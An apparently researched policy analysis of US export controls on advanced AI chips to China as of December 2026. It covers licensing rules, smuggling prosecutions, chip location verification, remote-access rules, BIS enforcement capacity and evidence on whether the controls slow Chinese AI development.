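Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, presents the November rule to investors as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as a tightening in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right. Controls became much looser for most of the world compared with the Diffusion rule as written. But BIS never enforced the Diffusion rule, and the November rule was stricter than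 what exporters had to do in practice.

BIS used its power to issue the rule without asking for comments first, and it is accepting them until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, so this suggests that the White House and the Treasury wanted a tougher policy than the bureau's leaders would have produced.

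Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the rule came out just as Trump was preparing to meet Xi in Asia. Their 2025 meeting had led to the suspension of one control, and the H200 decision followed within weeks. Their 2026 meetings had no comparable visible effect. BIS still tightened the rules before the November talks, and no change to the chip rules appears to have followed by 6 December. Nvidia's halt raises doubts about whether the H200 arrangement will last, but neither government has withdrawn it.

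The table shows how the rules stood in early December 2026.

| Shipment of advanced chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| More powerful chips, such as the B200, to China | Licence; presumption of denial |
| To a Chinese company's site in another country | Licence; presumption of denial |
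| To a data centre anywhere that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence; case-by-case review |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files reports |
| To the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia | Licence |
| To most close allies, such as Germany or Japan | No licence on grounds of destination alone |

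### Memory and chipmaking equipment

A country that cannot buy AI chips may try to make them, so the United States also controls two things that a manufacturer needs.

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked and placed next to the processor, so that data travels only a short distance. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large volumes. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required a licence for memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. A typical stack of the generation used in the H100 moves about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 for each square millimetre. The threshold therefore covers practically all the high-bandwidth memory that an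 AI chip designer would want.

The control applies to memory sold separately. Memory inside a finished AI chip counts as part of that chip. Every H200 exported to China therefore contains 141 gigabytes of a kind of memory that the government does not let companies sell to China separately. The buyer cannot easily move this memory into a Chinese processor, but no longer has to find memory for a Chinese chip of similar power.

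Export controls also cover the equipment used to make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips' patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. The October 2022 rule extended controls to American equipment for any Chinese factory making advanced processors or memory, and barred American engineers from supporting such factories without a licence. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own restrictions. Without these, Japanese and Dutch companies could have taken over the sales American companies lost. The December 2024 rules added 24 more types of equipment and put 140 organisations on the Entity List.

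Controls on chipmaking equipment have a longer-lasting effect than a ban on chips. An AI chip loses much of its value in a few years, while a factory that lacks the right machines stays behind until somebody invents a substitute. Equipment controls also depend more on other governments, because the United States can block Nvidia's exports by itself but needs the Netherlands and Japan to make equipment controls work.

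A Chinese designer might also order chips from a foreign factory under another company's name. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. A factory could rebut the presumption by relying on an approved designer or packaging company, or by showing that the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. This creates more work for factories such as TSMC's, but they are better placed than customs officers to recognise what they are making.

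### Sales to the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to become major centres for AI, and they have the money and energy to build very large data centres. Exports of advanced chips to both countries have needed a licence since 2023. American officials worried about their ties to China, and G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had to cut its links with Chinese suppliers to win American trust.

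Trump visited the region in May 2025 and announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is at least as powerful as the B200. Even at the B200's rating, 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of 1.26 billion, above the basic allowance of 790 million that the Diffusion rule would have given each country through 2027.

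Supporters of these sales argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway and that it is better for American companies to equip and run them than China's Huawei. The Gulf states also have more spare energy than many places in the United States. The main objection is that a foreign government will have physical control of frontier-scale computing. That government may be friendly today, but the machines will be there for years, and the United States would need its cooperation to switch them off. The licence conditions are the only leverage the United States keeps without further action, so it should set them before any chips leave and release the chips in stages.

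### Denial, weaker chips or conditional sales

Supporters of strict controls point out that the same chip can train a medical model or one that attacks power grids. An exporter cannot tell which it will train, and in China a private company may have to share its work with the military. Moolenaar said that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS similarly warns in the November rule that large amounts of computing power could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage.

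Denying licences costs American companies revenue and forces Chinese buyers to support Chinese chip makers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese competitors. Huang had a financial interest in selling to China, but people who gain nothing from Nvidia's sales share his concern.

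Selling China weaker chips is an attempt to keep its developers using American technology while withholding the best chips. Lutnick defended the H20 on these grounds in July 2025, saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run easily on Huawei's, so a developer who stays with Nvidia helps to keep the American system dominant.

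The argument depends on the weaker chip limiting what a buyer can do. About 2.3 H200s match the TPP of one B200, so a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up much of the difference by buying more chips. The limit therefore makes a large training run more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Lutnick's argument also depends on China buying the chips. Beijing understood the strategy because American officials had explained it on television, and it responded by restricting imports of both the H20 and the H200.

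The January rule is closer to the third choice, selling a powerful chip under conditions. The administration argues that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS also argues in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales are good for national security, because the revenue pays for American research and the conditions protect American supply.

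Some of those conditions are much stronger than others. The laboratory test is sound, because an American expert can examine the chip before it leaves. The supply conditions can also be checked against Nvidia's order books. But the ban on military use depends on what a Chinese buyer tells the exporter and on how the chips are later used in a Chinese data centre, where American inspectors have little access. The conditions therefore protect American customers from shortages better than they prevent the misuse that justified the controls.

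The government's 25 percent share makes the policy harder to trust. A government that reviews sales for danger should not earn money each time it approves one. BIS may well judge every application honestly, but outsiders cannot easily tell, particularly after reports that its head hurried the staff.

### Keeping options open

The Gladstone plan proposed supply-chain controls mainly to keep the government free to respond to whichever danger came first. Harris and colleagues did not claim to know which one would. Responding is much easier while the chips are still under American control.

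On that standard, wrongly approving a licence is a more serious mistake than wrongly refusing one, because it is harder to reverse. If BIS refuses a licence and later decides the risk was small, it can approve the sale the next year, and the seller loses a year of revenue and perhaps a customer. If it approves the sale and later regrets it, the chips are in China for good. The roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia may have delivered by October could, as a single cluster, repeat GPT-4's training run in about nine days at the working rate used for the breakout calculation, whereas the plan's example called for a warning time of 18 months. This comparison shows how far current policy has moved from the plan's way of setting limits, but it does not measure what the sales added, because GPT-4 is long out of date and Chinese companies already owned many chips.

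But refusing licences could lead Chinese companies to give up on American chips altogether, and the government could then no longer cut off their supply in a crisis. This is the best argument for continuing some sales, but it supports modest, steady sales, which keep the buyer dependent, much better than licences for 879,000 chips in six months. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence before the goods leave, so it could have approved small lots and reviewed the evidence before approving each new one.

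The November rule is more flexible in one respect, because the commerce secretary can add a country to the licence list without drawing up a new worldwide system. But BIS also deleted the control on model weights, the only standing rule that would have required a licence to send a closed frontier model's weights abroad. That control had flaws and BIS never enforced it, but if officials now need to stop such a transfer, they will have to improvise, as they did with Anthropic in June.

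The January conditions also rely on paperwork and a test before export, not on the on-chip reporting that the plan suggested exploring. After an H200 leaves the laboratory, the government learns how it is being used only if someone chooses to report it.

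## Enforcing chip controls

Officials have the most power over a chip before it leaves the United States, because the exporter still needs their approval. After that, they rely on paperwork, occasional visits and, when those fail, criminal charges.

### The licence application and the buyer

BIS judges a licence application largely on documents that the exporter supplies. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the documents for an H200 going to China include a list of any intended remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia or six other places. Officials can compare the names with the Entity List and intelligence reports, but they cannot learn from the list who will be using the chips a year later.

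BIS never reviews many sales because the seller concludes that no licence is needed. Whether one is needed often depends on who owns the buyer. On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the chip rules also cover Chinese companies' sites outside China. That requirement was already two and a half years old, so some exporters had presumably missed or ignored it.

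Sellers do catch some bad buyers. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three men of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported that, according to Nvidia, the men "failed to clear our diligence process" and got no chips from Nvidia.

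A buyer inside the United States is harder to screen because a domestic sale is not an export. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners had resold or leased advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The November rule requires a licence for many such shipments, but it exempts recipients with American headquarters. A company that Chinese investors own directly, with no parent company in China, might qualify for that exemption.

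### The shipment and the warehouse

A delivery record is weak evidence of where servers end up, as the largest known case shows. Prosecutors in New York allege that a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker used a Southeast Asian company as a front. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the group sent at least $510 million worth to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

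Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were gone and the group had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras later recorded the group relabelling some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Visiting the right building and counting the right number of boxes with the right serial numbers would therefore not have shown the inspectors where the chips were.

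The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, and his trial is due in March 2027. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) also links the scheme to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore.

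Other cases are smaller but similar. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that sent about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. A month later, prosecutors in Texas announced that Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found the same features across five prosecutions: buyers that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

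| Case | Goods involved | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Supermicro servers, New York, March 2026 | At least $510 million diverted, out of $2.5 billion bought | One guilty plea; co-founder's trial due in March 2027 |
| Thailand scheme, March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought but not supplied by Nvidia | Three men charged |
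| Los Angeles area, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested on three counts |

### Estimates of smuggling

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators find. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the best-known estimate of the total. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and on judgments about how much smuggling goes unreported.

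The top of that range is many times the bottom, so the estimate cannot show whether smuggling is rising or falling from year to year. But the court cases suggest the low end is too low. If a chip costs about $40,000 with its share of the server, the $510 million of Supermicro equipment held nearly 13,000 chips. One group would then have moved more chips in about three weeks of 2025 than the low estimate for all smugglers in all of 2024.

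The three largest cases in the table add up to at least $970 million, or roughly 24,000 chips at the same price. If the median is even roughly right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. Smuggling may also have changed since 2024. Chinese companies have less reason to smuggle H200s now that BIS licenses them, but they still cannot buy the B200 legally.

### Verifying a chip's location

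Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is. It relies on a secret key stored inside the chip and on the speed of light, both of which are hard to fake. A check has four steps.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses a matching public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number. The chip cannot prepare its answer early, because it does not know the number in advance.
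4. The server works out the farthest the chip could be.

If t is the time between question and answer and v is the speed of the signal, the greatest possible distance d is

d = v × t ÷ 2.

The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a verification server in Singapore. The server receives the chip's reply 7 milliseconds after sending a request, so the chip is at most 200 × 7 ÷ 2 = 700 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A cautious official could use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, in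 case someone has built an unusually fast link. This would raise the limit to 1,050 kilometres without changing the conclusion.

Someone disguising a chip's location can delay its reply to the server but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A chip in China therefore cannot appear to be in Malaysia, although a slow connection can make a chip in Malaysia look as if it might be in China. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 2,500 kilometres of the server, so it could be in either country. The server would then repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since the slower ones mostly reflect busy networks.

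Every millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so the method can often identify the region a chip is in but not the building. It works poorly near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, and officials using a server there could rule out China only if the reply came within about 1.5 milliseconds. They would therefore need servers close to the data centres they want to check.

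Running the checks should be cheap. Testing 100,000 chips every hour means about 28 short messages a second, which one ordinary computer could handle. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain keys that prove their identity, and in December 2025 the company announced optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips. Following up failures would cost more. If one chip in a thousand stopped responding each day, investigators would have 100 new cases daily, most of them probably caused by broken machines or cut cables. There is no public figure for the full cost.

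Security is a more serious objection. Someone who extracted a chip's key could put it in a cheap computer near the verification server and send the chip anywhere, so the whole system depends on how well the hardware protects the key. The added software might also contain flaws, and a record of where every advanced chip sits would interest foreign spies. Some customers keep sensitive networks off the internet. A trusted server inside the building could test those chips, but officials would then have to make sure nobody moved the server.

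Foreign customers may also fear that a chip able to report its location can serve the US government in other ways. Chinese officials have already used suspicions of hidden controls to discourage purchases of the H20. A location check doesn't need the ability to read a customer's data or switch off a chip, and independent experts could confirm this if Nvidia let them inspect the code. An inspection would not reassure buyers who reasonably worry that a later update could add those abilities.

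### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would originally have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is much looser. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it requires a "chip security mechanism" within a year but lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds. The choices include signals from the chip and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so the department could comply without continuously verifying any chip's location.

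Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, argues that periodic audits are not enough because owners can prepare for them, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear arms control. The Supermicro case supports this argument because the replicas were built to defeat scheduled audits, which Commerce could choose under the act.

Industry has reportedly given conflicting answers on whether the stricter choice is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia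 did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account.

In November the bill was one of three on chip security that negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. It had not become law by 6 December. Even if Congress enacted it that month, the main requirement might not apply to exporters until December 2027.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

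A Chinese company that cannot buy a B200 may be able to rent one in another country's data centre and use it over the internet. For years this was lawful, because BIS did not count remote use as an export. A location check would not detect this, since the chip is where its owner said it would be.

The Megaspeed case brought the problem to public attention. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the government confirmed in November a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department and said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

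The November 2026 rule is meant to close the gap by controlling the hardware. An exporter needs a licence to supply hardware to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP if the exporter has "knowledge" of the rental, which in export law includes being aware that it is highly likely. Morrison Foerster notes that a data centre that starts renting that much to Chinese customers after delivery needs its own licence, and that sites networked to work as one count together. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

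The limit is low enough to obstruct frontier training. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H200s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But a Chinese company could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. This would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers and social media users see. BIS considers these systems harmless, but the same chips can train a language model overnight. An official checking the exemption would need records of what the chips were doing, which the customer has good reasons to keep private.

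The rule also largely does not affect data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law to let Commerce require a licence when a foreign company uses a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. If it did, Commerce would still have to write rules on which customers and how much computing power the licences cover.

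Any such control depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, somewhat as banks do, and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule.

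The Cloud Security Act, a newer and less demanding bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help providers that worry about breaking a customer's confidence, but it would do little about those that avoid checking who is paying for several hundred chips. Requiring checks only above a certain amount of computing power would cover those providers while sparing small customers the paperwork.

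### The bureau's capacity

BIS is small for the work it has to do. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from about $191 million. American companies export roughly $2.1 trillion of goods a year, so the bureau has about 11 cents for every $1,000 of exports. Most of those goods need no licence, but BIS handles close to 40,000 licence applications a year, for goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts.

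In recent years BIS has had around 600 staff, including fewer than 200 criminal investigators. It has made roughly 1,500 checks a year on how foreign buyers use controlled goods of all kinds. In 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, although much of the known chip smuggling passes through that region. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars in smuggled chips with the bureau's much smaller resources. The Supermicro buyer alone spent more than ten times the bureau's annual budget on servers.

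More money for an enforcement agency, even if it doubled the number of investigators, would achieve little if the agency's leaders stopped the important cases. Commerce halted its inquiry into Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to a New York Times investigation described in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). The order of events does not prove that the lawyer caused the halt. But Megaspeed later became the subject of a Justice Department criminal investigation, and The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported that the affair had exposed divisions within the administration.

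The November rule adds to BIS's workload by requiring it to review shipments to five more countries and licences for foreign data centres. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The threat of these penalties may be the easiest way to enforce the controls, since Singapore and Malaysia can send inspectors to a local warehouse with far less effort than Washington can.

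### What an inspector would need to see

A chip control is enforced if officials can find out where the chips are and who is using them without having to trust the exporter or the buyer. The table compares what officials can usually check as of December 2026 with the evidence they would want.

| Step | What officials can check now | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | The exporter's documents and, for H200s going to China, an American laboratory's tests | A record of which claims BIS checked for itself |
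| Buyer | Company registers, the Entity List and intelligence | The people who own and fund the buyer |
| Shipment | Customs papers and serial numbers | Matching records from each company that handled the goods |
| Installed location | Occasional visits | Signed replies from working chips, or visits without warning |
| Remote customer | The data centre's own account of its customers | Verified identities matched to records of computing use |

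An inspector can detect replica servers by testing a random sample. One inspection in court records that EconoTimes reviewed involved 2,107 servers. If a tenth of the servers at a site that size were replicas, an inspector who tested 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1 percent were replicas, the inspector would need to test about 300 for a similar chance. Each test should require a chip to switch on and sign a random number, which a replica cannot do, however convincing its label. The inspector also has to choose the servers on the day of the inspection, because a buyer who knows in advance which ones will be tested can keep those and sell the rest.

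## Whether chip controls slow other countries' AI development

Supporters of chip controls usually argue that if China gets fewer advanced chips, its companies should take longer to build dangerous models, giving the United States time to put safeguards in place. For this to work, the controls must leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, the shortage must hold back Chinese models, and the delay must make people safer. There is good evidence on computing power, much less on models, and very little on safety.

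### China's computing power

Researchers add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1, and the Ascend 910C, the best AI chip Huawei made in 2025, counts as about 0.76.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Somala (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia is estimated to make 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent using the high end of Huawei's confidence interval and the low end of Nvidia's.

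High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck, so Somala counted chips by working out where the company could get memory for them. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory, 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Chinese firms had built up more than ten million foreign memory stacks before the American restriction of December 2024 took effect, and Somala expects them to run out in 2026. A control can evidently take two years to have its full effect, so the Chinese models of 2025 are a poor test of the restriction.

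SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The two views are compatible, because an AI chip also needs memory to work. But half of Huawei's 2026 chips already use no high-bandwidth memory, and if designers get better at designing chips without it, Somala's forecasts for later years will be too low.

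The comparison with Nvidia leaves out Chinese designers such as Alibaba and Cambricon, and it counts everything Nvidia sells worldwide, not just what stays in America. It also uses the chips' theoretical speeds, which probably overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with data on domestic production. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will rise to about 15 percent by 2031.

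Customs records are unreliable when sellers lie about where goods are going. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Across Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, the total would be about 1.6 million to 2.9 million. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million.

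Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which counts of chips inside China do not include. A South China Morning Post report, summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, Chinese companies got more computing power from foreign data centres than Huawei will produce all year. The forecast for 2027 was made before the November rule on remote access and is now probably too high.

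The table collects the main estimates. It mixes annual production with accumulated stocks, so the rows should not be added together.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 | The memory Huawei can obtain |
| Nvidia's worldwide output, 2026 | 23 million | Nvidia's chip volumes and speeds |
| H200-class chips delivered to China, quarter to October 2026 | About 80,000 | Nvidia's revenue and an assumed price |
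| Foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, 2026 | About 1 million | Press report, before the November rule |
| Chips smuggled into China, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI's median and range |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | Three times the smuggled amount |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | Epoch AI's median |

China has legally imported few chips so far, but only because most of the licensed chips never arrived. BIS had approved licences for 879,000 chips by May 2026. If these were nearly all H200-class, their combined computing power was about equal to that of Huawei's whole output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. On these numbers, American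 licensing decisions can change China's supply over the next two years at least as much as Huawei's production can.

### What 100,000 chips can do

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so at 40 percent of their rated speed 100,000 of them, as many as ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission to buy, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds.

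China may already have a site of roughly this size that uses only Huawei chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the buildings now operating at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia have the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use, and assumed the buildings were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time.

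At the same 40 percent, that campus could finish the run in about 36 days, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 80 days. Huawei's software may not reach 40 percent, and at 20 percent the central estimate rises to 71 days. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the campus's capacity and would need about two and a half days at 40 percent.

A training run of 10^26 operations is still within China's reach under the controls, but the controls limit what else its developers can do at the same time. A laboratory needs chips for many experiments before a large training run and for serving customers afterwards. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A Chinese company with a tenth as many chips has to cut back on research to serve more users, or the reverse.

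### How far Chinese models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. For each model with downloadable weights, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

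The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better model, so two estimates may differ by a few weeks only because they were made on different dates.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index since January was four months. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

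The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Some models were probably trained on the public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the United States and China, because a Chinese company can keep a stronger model closed and American companies have models they have not released.

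### Why the lag does not measure the controls

Determining the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them. The lag only shows how far Chinese models are behind American ones, and it depends on many things besides chips.

By Raschka's own figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed frontier by 177 days, almost twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls don't keep Amazon from buying chips. Amazon may have put less effort into its model or made worse choices, but its lag shows that a developer can be six months behind for reasons unrelated to chip controls.

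Another reason Chinese AI firms own fewer chips than their American rivals is that they earn less money. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese firms would presumably still own fewer chips even if BIS let them buy whatever they could afford.

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose Chinese models are 8 points behind on some index. If the leaders gain 2 points a month, the lag is four months. If they gain 4 points a month, the lag is two months, although the Chinese models are no closer in ability. Faster progress by the leaders could explain part of the fall in the British institute's estimate.

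The same problem affects arguments that the controls have failed. Chinese models stayed close to the frontier while their developers smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained on the answers of American models. That is a reason to doubt the enforcement of the controls, but enforced controls might still have an effect. The November rule might have provided a cleaner test, but Anthropic and OpenAI started policing distillation much more aggressively in September. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

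### What Chinese developers say, and what they use instead

Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because they had used less computation to train it.

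The complaints grew after the November rule. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans. Moonshot is more exposed. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report in The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and that these chips were vital in training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. A researcher at another leading company said that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training.

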